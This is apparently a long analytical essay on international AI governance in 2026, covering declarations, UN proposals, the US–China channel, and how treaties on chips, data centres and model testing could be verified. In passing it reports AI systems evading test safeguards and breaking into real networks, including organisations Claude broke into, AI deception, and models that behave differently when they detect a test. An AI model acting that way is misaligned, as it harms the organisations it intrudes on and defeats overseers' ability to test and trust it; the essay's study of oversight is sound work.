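Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a way to decide which areas of AI policy need international cooperation. They point out that cooperation takes resources and that many AI issues don't need it. For each area, they ask whether harm crosses borders, whether firms can escape a rule by moving, whether some states lack the capacity to govern the problem alone, and whether national rules need to fit together.

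Of the nine areas the project examined, five would benefit strongly from international rules: oversight of companies that supply computing power, content provenance (records of where a text or image came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, from the Centre for Future Generations, one of the project's partners, concludes that these four should remain national or at least be less international.

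Dennis and colleagues rate kinds of policy, not kinds of risk. The table applies their four considerations to three risks, and the answers are matters of judgement, not their findings.

| | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Influence on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm crosses borders | Yes, if the disease is infectious | Yes, if the system can reach foreign networks | Sometimes, but most of it falls where the users live |
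| Firms can escape by moving | Yes, especially with open-weight models | Partly, by renting computers abroad | Hardly, since they still need the users |
| Some states lack capacity | Yes, few can test for it | Yes, few can test for it | Yes, particularly for small languages |
| Rules need to fit together | Yes, for tests and incident reports | Yes, for tests and incident reports | For labels, but less for content |

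The case for a common rule is strong for biological misuse, though for a somewhat different reason than in the two-state example. One state without safeguards may be enough to cause a pandemic that harms every state. Suppose it is, and that safeguards cost each state 4 while a pandemic makes each state lose 10. If the other state has safeguards, a state loses 4 with its own and 10 without, so it has no reason to cheat. If the other state has none, it loses 14 with its own and 10 without, so it is better off without them. Each state will therefore adopt safeguards as long as it trusts the other to do so. An agreement mainly has to reassure each state that the other will comply, which should be easier than preventing two states from cheating when both would gain by it.

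Loss of control resembles this case if one escaped system could harm everybody. But states in a race are also tempted to cheat, because a state that delays its own developers may fear that a rival will build AGI first. States also disagree much more about how likely the harm is. A government that thinks a model might escape and cause a catastrophe will want safeguards at home whatever others do, while one that regards the danger as science fiction will see no reason to sign an agreement.

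Influence on opinion meets the test least well. A misleading assistant mostly harms the people who use it, and their own government can regulate it as a condition of sale. The influence-based argument supports rules on products better than the aim-based argument does, but its case for global agreement is weaker because national governments can make many of those rules by themselves.

National safeguards are not always enough. In a covert campaign from abroad, the sender may want to harm the other country. A small country may also lack bargaining power. If Barbados demanded the kill switch that Mia Mottley asked for, a company might stop selling there, but it would be more reluctant to leave the whole Caribbean. Small states could also share the cost of testing models in their own languages. These are good reasons for some states to cooperate, though a regional agreement might work as well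 as a global one.

### Disagreement over acceptable speech

A treaty on influence would also be difficult because states disagree about what people may say. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, while the US constitution protects it. China requires chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", which many other governments would regard as a requirement to manipulate. Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* notes that states responded to the rise of the internet by trying to govern the information crossing their borders. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* lists ideological differences among the general obstacles to cooperation. These differences matter more for a treaty on influence than for a rule about pathogens.

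Even an agreed definition of manipulation might not help, because each government would still decide for itself what was deceptive. A government might call an accurate report of its own corruption deceptive, and cite the treaty when ordering a company to stop its assistant from repeating the report. People living under that government could be better off without the treaty.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recognises that states see the risks differently, and proposes a shared scale modelled on the one for nuclear accidents. That may work for intrusions into computer systems. A scale for persuasion is harder to imagine, because governments would need to agree about politics to use it, which they don't need to do to measure a radiation leak.

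The same paper suggests a worldwide network for tracing AI-generated content. This fits the finding that provenance is worth internationalising, and it avoids the dispute over speech to some extent, because a video can be labelled as machine-made without anyone judging whether it is true. A tracing network might also help a government identify its critics, so the agreement would need to limit what the labels revealed about people. States could probably also agree to require disclosure when someone is talking to an AI, and reporting of serious incidents. The persuasion experiments suggest that disclosure would do little to make the systems less persuasive, so the safeguards that are easiest to agree on may be among the least effective against manipulation.

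### Two states host most of the leading developers

An agreement among all states may seem unnecessary when so few of them host dangerous AI systems. Tanner and colleagues report an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argued that frontier rules could concentrate on five to ten companies. On these figures, the two governments could apply safeguards to most frontier AI, and the United States could cover much of it alone.

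This objection is largely right about where an agreement has to start. The claim that "no state can contain them alone" is clearly true of Barbados but much less clearly true of the United States. However, Belfield acknowledges that the case for concentrating on a few giants would weaken if researchers found ways to do more with less computing power, or to spread training across many sites. People in other countries can also misuse or alter the open-weight models that the giants have built.

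The two hosts might agree on too little, even if both were sensible and well informed. If safeguards in the first version of the two-state example cost 8 instead of 4, the hosts would bear 8 each with safeguards and 6 each without, so they would agree to do nothing. But if a third state, which has no developer, suffers 3 from each host without safeguards, the three states together would bear 16 with safeguards and 18 without. If the third state paid each host 2.5 to adopt them, the hosts would bear 5.5 each and the third state 5, so all three would be better off, but it can make that offer only if the hosts negotiate with it.

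The United Nations has 191 members besides the United States and China. Few could contribute much money, but some could offer other things, such as electricity, markets or parts of the chip supply chain. The United States and China could make a deal first and admit other states later. Until they did, people in those other states would have no more say over the risks than before.

### When one market's rules spread

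Rules can also cross borders without agreement between countries. When the European Union (EU) required phones to have the same charging port, Apple changed its iPhones worldwide, presumably because making two versions would have cost more. People call this the Brussels effect. If it worked for AI, the EU or California could set rules for much of the world, and other governments would have less need to negotiate.

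Whether safeguards need agreement between states depends on how companies respond to one state's rules. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes a simple game in which a government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then either comply or try to avoid the rule by exploiting differences between countries. If they avoid it, the government can tolerate this or extend its rules beyond its borders. A company with many European customers will often comply with European rules, but it must then decide whether to follow them elsewhere too.

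That decision is likely to differ from one safeguard to another. A company that tests a model for help with biological weapons before selling it in France has tested the same model that it sells in Brazil, so Brazilians benefit too. But a notice on the screen, a filter or a limit on political advice is easy to switch off outside Europe. Rules about development should therefore spread more easily between countries than rules about how a product interacts with its users. This partly helps the argument, since national governments can handle the second kind more easily.

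One market's rules can't reach companies that don't need to sell there, such as a laboratory with no product or a developer that serves only its home country. A company might also withhold its best model from Europe and sell it elsewhere. Countries that rely on foreign law also have to accept changes to it. Tanner and colleagues note that in 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Brazilians who had been counting on those duties had no vote on the delay.

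## What states have proposed and signed

A country that doesn't want to depend on rules made in Brussels or California has to negotiate with other countries. Between 21 September and 23 November 2026, governments produced two joint declarations, a channel between the United States and China, and a suggestion for a treaty, but no actual treaty. In the same period, the UN Secretary-General asked them for a common framework.

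### A deadline set by campaigners

In September 2025 an open letter, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that would be banned under all circumstances. No state has signed the letter. Its signatories are more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations. Some of the individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, work for companies that would have to obey the bans.

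The signatories' reasons are that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and make engineered pandemics, disinformation and large-scale manipulation more likely. They add that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively.

The organisers give examples of possible red lines without endorsing any of them. One is a ban on deploying AI that persuades better than human experts and is used to manipulate large populations. AI out-persuaded elite debaters in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so it may already meet the first condition, and the ban would depend mostly on the second. Another example would prohibit developing or deploying systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Pachocki has also put his name to OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher. That plan is compatible with the red line if OpenAI's managers authorise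 each step, but a red line wouldn't restrain a company much if the company could authorise its own work.

The organisers' plan for 2026 is less ambitious than their deadline. They hoped that by the end of the year either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or willing ministers would issue a statement launching them. Even if that plan succeeded, the negotiations would start in 2026 rather than finish.

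### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Finland had two signatories, its president and its prime minister. By the eve of the Bridgetown summit in November, 32 states and the Commission had joined, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China took part (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

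The leaders gave three reasons for acting: frontier models were developing rapidly, AI systems had recently evaded test safeguards and broken into real systems, and leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace efforts to manage the risks. They asked companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

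These requests don't fit the leaders' reasons very well. The break-ins happened while companies were testing models, so a demand for more testing should include a duty to contain the tests. The leaders didn't explicitly ask for one. They also asked companies for "mandatory" testing, although only a government can make testing a legal duty.

### What an agency modelled on the nuclear one would do

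People who want an international institution for AI often have the International Atomic Energy Agency in mind. Besides inspecting nuclear material, it writes safety standards and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. The agency can't fine anyone or close a reactor, but if its inspectors find that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, the agency's board of member states can report that country to the UN Security Council.

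A similar agency for AI might have governments declare the largest data centres and training runs on their territory. Developers would give inspectors access to their models, and the inspectors would run tests that all the members had agreed on. If the tests showed that a new model could break into well-defended power grids, the agency would tell its members, who could strengthen their grids and decide together whether to ask the host government to delay the release. Countries that couldn't afford their own testing institute could rely on the agency's results.

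Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that the world might also need an institution to set common technical standards for AI. He cited the nuclear agency and the International Telecommunication Union as examples, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). The Union coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards so that equipment works across borders, but it doesn't inspect factories. A similar AI body would be easier for governments to accept, because it could tell companies how to test a model without checking whether they had done it. The organisers of the red lines campaign want a stronger institution, a technical body that verifies compliance by any company in any country.

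An AI agency modelled too closely on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would leave a large gap in inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises accept inspections voluntarily, at sites they offer. The AI equivalent would be inspecting every country except the United States and China. The IAEA also makes its agreements with governments, but private companies own most frontier models. Each host government would therefore need a national law to let inspectors in.

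### Framework conventions

In the same speech, Balakrishnan said states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework.

A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on an objective, general principles and a way to keep meeting, but leave most of the detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. States adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, for example, but did not set binding emission limits for industrialised countries until the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. They moved faster on ozone, adopting the Vienna Convention in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in September 1987.

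This form suits problems that governments recognize but don't agree on how to solve. States could join an AI convention before anyone had settled which tests to use, and a later protocol could replace a test that had stopped working. But some states may join the convention and not its more demanding protocols, as the United States did when it joined the climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

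The delay between a convention and its protocol is more serious for AI than it was for the ozone layer. The UN's scientific panel found a range of doubling times for the complexity of the tasks AI can handle, and six months is within that range. At that rate, complexity would double five times in the two and a half years that separated the ozone convention from its protocol, reaching about 32 times its starting level. In the five years between the climate convention and Kyoto, it would double ten times, reaching about a thousand times its starting level. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Even so, negotiators would be wise to put capability thresholds in an annex that experts can amend quickly, and to include a few duties, such as incident reporting, in the convention itself.

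One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign.

This convention is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and part of it is close to the influence-based argument. Its parties must seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely and their fair access to public debate. They must also seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

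The duties apply most directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party decides how to address the risks from other companies, so a party could impose almost no requirements on a popular chatbot. The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. It therefore deals mainly with deployed systems and does little about risks that arise during training.

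Signing the convention doesn't by itself bind a state to these duties. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and then only for states that have ratified. The United States signed under President Biden. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats that signature as part of an approach to international institutions that the second Trump administration seems to have abandoned.

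### The Paris Declaration and its growing list of signatories

The Paris signatories of 9 November went further than the 22 leaders by including companies and extending their commitments to training and internal use. They agreed to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and in a shared public repository. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage abroad.

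The developers' promises leave them considerable discretion. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. A developer that admits few outsiders today could therefore argue that it may continue to do so. All the signatories committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents, but they left open whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

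Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported criticism from CeSIA, a French safety organisation, that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA helps to run the red lines campaign, so it prefers prohibitions. But BetaKit, which has no such interest, also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

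Published counts of the signatories differ because the declaration stayed open and governments kept joining.

| Source of the count | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's list, 9 November | 6 | 10 |
| The Netherlands' list, 10 November | 9 | 9 |
| Gill, shortly before 23 November | 17 | 10 |
| Macron, 23 November | 18 leaders | 11 "AI leaders" |

The Prime Minister of Canada published the first list and noted that the declaration remained open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. All three had taken part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so they probably approved the declaration slightly too late for the first list. The number of governments rose from nine to 17 over the next two weeks. The final increase, from 17 to 18, may not reflect another country,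 because Gill counted states and Macron counted leaders, and one country can account for two leaders, as Finland did in September.

The Canadian version lists ten companies and the Dutch version nine, because the Dutch list lacks Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. This may be an oversight, since Gill later counted ten again. The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include verification among the results that the signatories want urgently, but the Canadian version does not.

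US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The UN panel estimates that the United States and China have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so all other states together could apply the declaration directly to only the remaining tenth. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, which partly makes up for the absence of the US government's signature.

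Nobody can yet hold them to those promises. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that Macron, in his message to the Bridgetown summit, argued that market access should be conditional on agreeing to the Paris principles. If the 18 leaders' governments adopted that condition, Google and Meta would have a strong commercial reason to sign. But the governments would first have to turn the principles into requirements a regulator could check.

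### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two standing bodies on AI: a scientific panel, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others. CSIS reports that the Assembly approved both by consensus after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica, but that the United States soon opposed the whole approach. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council on the eve of the Dialogue's launch that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

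Neither body can make rules, and the Dialogue excludes military AI. Its main achievement so far is broad attendance. According to allAfrica, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first meeting, in July 2026, had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. The Dialogue is the closest thing to a forum open to all states, but so far it has produced only discussion.

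At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Guterres asked states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" that would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent oversight of advanced models. He also asked them to develop the framework within the next year, in a statement that Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* (2026) took from the news agency AFP.

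This would be less than a framework convention. Before the summit, Gill said the framework would be a structure countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted assessments countries could compare, common terminology, and shared lessons from serious incidents, but not one model for everyone.

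Even that could help a great deal. Gill cited figures showing that high-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to incidents such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six. If a model found a flaw in widely used banking software, a government without a team might not learn of an attack until customers complained. Guterres has also proposed a fund to build such capacity. Berliner Zeitung reported that he hopes for about $3 billion in initial pledges, but that the hosts' closing declaration named no donors.

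The same report found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing to support the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so he has little time left to seek them himself. He plans to recommend that his successor pay special attention to controlling AI, Mediafax reported.

### China's proposals and the channel with the United States

China has been much more supportive of UN negotiations than the United States has. Three days after the Trump administration published its AI plan in July 2025, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan that treats the UN as the main forum for making rules. That month its premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Chinese officials say that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", and much of their argument is about poorer countries' access to AI.

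CSIS interprets this as an attempt to weaken American leadership and gain influence while the United States withdraws. That may well be part of the motive, but a government can make a reasonable proposal for selfish reasons. A better test of China's commitment is what it accepts for its own developers. It signed neither the September nor the November declaration, although the incident reports and outside evaluation that the signatories asked for seem compatible with its stated position.

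The United States and China have started talks on AI. Senior officials met on 20 September 2026 and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported on 25 September in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a statement a day later, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Berliner Zeitung also reported that the two countries were setting up an AI hotline.

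If agents in an American company's test broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the Chinese government might take this for an attack by the American state and prepare to retaliate. A channel would let American officials explain what had happened and how to stop the agents. It wouldn't prevent the break-in or help a hospital in Kenya. The channel includes the two states missing from the Paris list, but no others can join.

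### What the signatories cite instead of developers' aims

The table sets out the reasons that each instrument's supporters give and what they want or have agreed to.

| Instrument | Reasons given | Stage covered | Binding? | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Human rights and democracy, including people's freedom to form opinions | Mainly systems in use | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | European states, the EU, the US and others; not China |
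| China's action plan (July 2025) | Unequal access, need for common rules | General | No | China's own proposal |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (August 2025) | Need for evidence, gaps between countries | General, civilian AI only | No | Open to all UN members; the US objects |
| Red lines call (September 2025) | Future capabilities, manipulation, deceptive behaviour | Development and use | No | Individuals and organisations |
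| Call for Control (21 September 2026) | Incidents, speed of progress, warnings | Mainly testing before deployment | No | 20 states and the European Commission, later 32 states |
| US–China channel (25 September 2026) | Incidents | After something goes wrong | No | The US and China |
| Singapore's suggestion (26 September 2026) | Loss of control, weapons, political and economic disruption | Before deployment and in use | It would be, if states adopted it | No list of supporters |
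| Paris Declaration (9 November 2026) | Cross-border risks, misuse, loss of control | Training, internal use and release | No | 6 governments at first, later 18 leaders; about 10 companies |
| Bridgetown appeal (23 November 2026) | Outages, cyberattacks, developers' warnings, power of a few companies | Mainly testing and oversight | No | The UN and Barbados as hosts |

None of these reasons is that companies are trying to build AGI. The signatories of the red lines call come closest when they predict that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities, but this is a forecast about the technology and would be just as worrying if nobody intended the result. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" reflects the Trump administration's official name for AI of every kind, not what developers want to build.

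Balakrishnan said it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the "huge financial incentives" for companies that already have frontier models. He based his case for safeguards on the three dangers in the table, not on the companies' motives.

Developers' statements do appear among the reasons given, but as warnings. The 22 leaders cited executives who fear that development could outpace control, and Guterres cited developers who are "sounding the alarm". This use of such statements seemed the most defensible earlier, because developers can see models before anyone else does. Their stated aim may also strengthen these warnings, since the danger of AGI is less hypothetical to a government when the person warning about it is also trying to build it.

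There are also diplomatic reasons for leaving the aim out. OpenAI and Microsoft were very unlikely to sign a declaration that treated their main ambition as an offence, and many of the governments involved want powerful AI industries of their own. The omission therefore shows that a growing number of governments could agree on safeguards without mentioning the aim, but it doesn't prove that the aim is irrelevant.

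The two declarations of 2026 contain nearly as little about influence on people's decisions, although it was prominent in the Council of Europe's convention and the red lines call. The 22 leaders don't mention manipulation or persuasion, and the Paris signatories single out cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. States that disagree about acceptable speech may have found these dangers easier to discuss. A developer could probably keep its Paris promises even if its assistant steered Nadia towards a sponsor's pension fund.

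## Objections about enforcement, power and cost

Even if the first four premises are true, and states turn the Paris promises into a treaty that also covers assistants like Nadia's, the treaty could do more harm than good. According to Premise 5, it wouldn't, because safeguards would reduce the risks without unacceptable drawbacks. Critics reply that nobody could enforce such a treaty, that the states that matter most would stay out, that whoever ran it would have dangerous powers, and that the harm from delays would outweigh the gain in safety.

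### What inspectors can check about a product

A deployed system is fairly easy to check because a regulator can buy access to it. An evaluator in Nairobi can open an ordinary account, ask an assistant a thousand questions about pensions and count how often it leaves out the fees. If another government doubts her result, it can repeat the test.

Her test would not show what the model could do without its filters. To find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators need a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply. They also need to know that the model the developer sells is the one they tested. One way to check is with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's parameters that changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors with access to the company's servers could compare the fingerprints of the tested model and the one being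 sold.

Incident reports are harder to check. Inspectors can compare a company's reports with complaints from victims, but some of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed anything. If a company reports no incidents, inspectors may not be able to tell whether it had none or didn't look for them.

### Finding chips and data centres

To enforce rules about training, inspectors have to know what large collections of chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides this into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers are using chips as declared, and that there are no undeclared uses.

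The paper describes six methods. Chips could keep records of what they run. Devices on the cables between chips could intercept data and compare it with what the developer declared. Sensors could measure a data centre's power use, while inspectors reran part of a declared training run to see whether the results matched. The other three methods, whistleblowing, staff interviews and spying, rely on people and could start soon, but many of the hardware methods do not exist yet or have not been thoroughly tested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that most of the hardware checks best suited to a treaty need more research, and that those available now would be of little use for one.

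Imperfect detection methods can work well together. Suppose a state would gain $2 billion from a secret training run but lose $5 billion in trade if others discovered it. The run would lose money on average if the chance of discovery were above 40%. If each method independently has a 30% chance of discovering the run, one method isn't enough, but two have a 51% chance between them, the three that rely on people have 66%, and all six have 88%. These numbers are invented, and the methods may not be independent. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

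The $5 billion penalty is also doubtful, because few countries could impose a serious loss on the United States or China. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

The best case against enforcement comes from people who want agreements to work. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a data centre could become before each enforcement method failed. They expect that inspectors could control the chips in known data centres, if necessary by cutting off the power. They also think inspectors could track new chips, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory these need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

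Chips that are already hidden are hard to find. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a site just below that size could pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month, and California's 10^26 in under ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey by Epoch AI, a research group, that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. About 3.4 million of the rest belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners, and a hidden site of 10,000 chips would need only 0.3% of those.

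If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. But developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) nevertheless concludes that states could probably verify many agreements, even if they had to do so very soon. It adds that this would take substantial political will and some participation from the countries under inspection, which sceptics doubt they would provide.

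Inspections of large data centres and of products for sale can both miss altered open-weight models. Someone who downloads a model and trains away its safeguards may not need a large data centre, and may never offer the result for sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that people can also remove or forge the records of where such a model came from.

| What inspectors want to know | How they could check | What could defeat the check |
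|---|---|---|
| How a product treats its users | Buying it and testing it | Updates after the test |
| Whether a model has a dangerous ability | Testing it without filters, then comparing fingerprints | A model that behaves differently when it detects a test |
| Whether a developer reports its incidents | Complaints from victims, whistleblowers | Victims who noticed nothing, frightened staff |
| What a known data centre is doing | Chip records, cable devices, power sensors | Unfinished or untested equipment |
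| Whether there are hidden data centres | Satellites, sales records, spying | Small sites |
| What people do with altered open-weight models | Investigation after harm | Private copies, forged or missing records |

The enforcement objection is weakest against rules on products that companies sell openly. It is stronger against limits on training, which are closer to the kind of rule that the argument from developers' stated aim requires.

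### Germs and uranium

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) recounts how states worked for about a decade on a protocol that would have added inspectors, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the negotiations collapsed. The draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and let inspectors visit them. The US government objected that this would not catch cheats and would expose its biodefence research and its companies' secrets.

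Both objections also apply to AI. Just as defensive research on germs can resemble work on weapons, a training run for a better programming assistant can look much like one for a better hacking tool. A developer would also worry that inspectors might copy its model. Since 2001, the United States and Russia have each accused the other of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and no inspectorate has existed to settle the matter.

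Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because a bomb needs rare material that they can weigh, and making that material usually takes large, distinctive buildings. Even so, they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. They visited the sites Iraq declared, while much of the work went on elsewhere. States later gave the International Atomic Energy Agency wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

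Nuclear inspection is a reasonable guide to checking the largest training runs, because chips, like uranium, are hard to hide in bulk. The biological protocol is a better guide to what might happen if states tried to control published models, which, like germs, anyone can copy.

Ryan instead concludes from the protocol's failure that states should start designing verification early. This seems right, but more time may not be enough. By 2001 the negotiators had already spent ten years on the protocol, but they lacked American consent. President Trump later suggested a technical remedy, telling the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the White House would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. His administration therefore accepts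 the principle of international verification for biological weapons but does not accept it for AI.

### Why the United States refuses

According to CSIS, the second Trump administration declined to sign even the non-binding declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In its AI plan that July, the administration accused many international efforts of promoting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or of letting Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

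The president's science adviser gave the fullest defence of this policy in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local because countries have different needs. In his view, policies that focus on "speculative risks" protect established companies from competition and keep developing countries out of the AI economy, and central control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. He also warned that fear could hold back AI as it had held back nuclear power, a source of abundance that the world left largely unused for decades.

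After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump told reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The American lead, which Finke puts at about seven months, is a good reason not to share research with China, but a weaker reason to refuse common testing, because testing would slow both countries' companies and might leave the lead much the same.

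The administration has since become more willing to cooperate, though not to accept global rules. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the administration was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. On 20 November he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

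The day before, Trump had told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" at the same gathering.

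This refusal leaves more room for agreement than it seems to. Kratsios told the Security Council in September that Americans' representatives would regulate for Americans, and that other governments should "do the same for your people", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Countries could follow this advice and still agree to use the same tests and report the same kinds of incidents, with each parliament passing its own law and no global regulator. But they would have to promise not to drop the tests when a rival gained ground, and the administration has not offered that promise.

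### An agreement without the United States or China

States could still do some useful things without either country, such as testing products sold in their own markets, pooling their evaluators and warning each other about incidents. They also have more influence over chips than their small share of computing power suggests. The Netherlands, which joined the Paris Declaration, is home to ASML, and two of the three companies that make the fast memory are South Korean. The Dutch and South Korean governments could make sales conditional on inspection, but both rely on the United States for defence and would be unlikely to do so against its wishes.

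An agreement that included the United States but not China would cover most frontier developers. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar arrangement, in which democracies would coordinate their rules and restrict adversaries' access to advanced chips. Ryan objects that a coalition can't inspect the places it excludes, and that a pathogen designed with AI would threaten both members and outsiders. He would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting the standards. But Amodei treats universal membership as a later goal, and a coalition could begin testing now, while a universal agreement might take years.

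American companies could easily object to rules that did not bind China. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists seem to have reversed a push for regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict rules would give China the lead. They also report that China's government retreated from stricter proposals amid similar fears of falling behind.

One solution is a treaty that takes effect only when both countries have ratified it. Neither would have to go first, but either could block the treaty for everyone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, has a similar condition. It requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force.

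### Power for companies and governments

Kratsios's warning about established companies is plausible because testing has fixed costs. If an independent evaluation cost $10 million, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue from the third quarter of 2026, but half the annual revenue of a new firm that brings in $20 million a year. Large companies also have the staff to sit on the committees that design the tests, and could recommend tests that their own models already pass.

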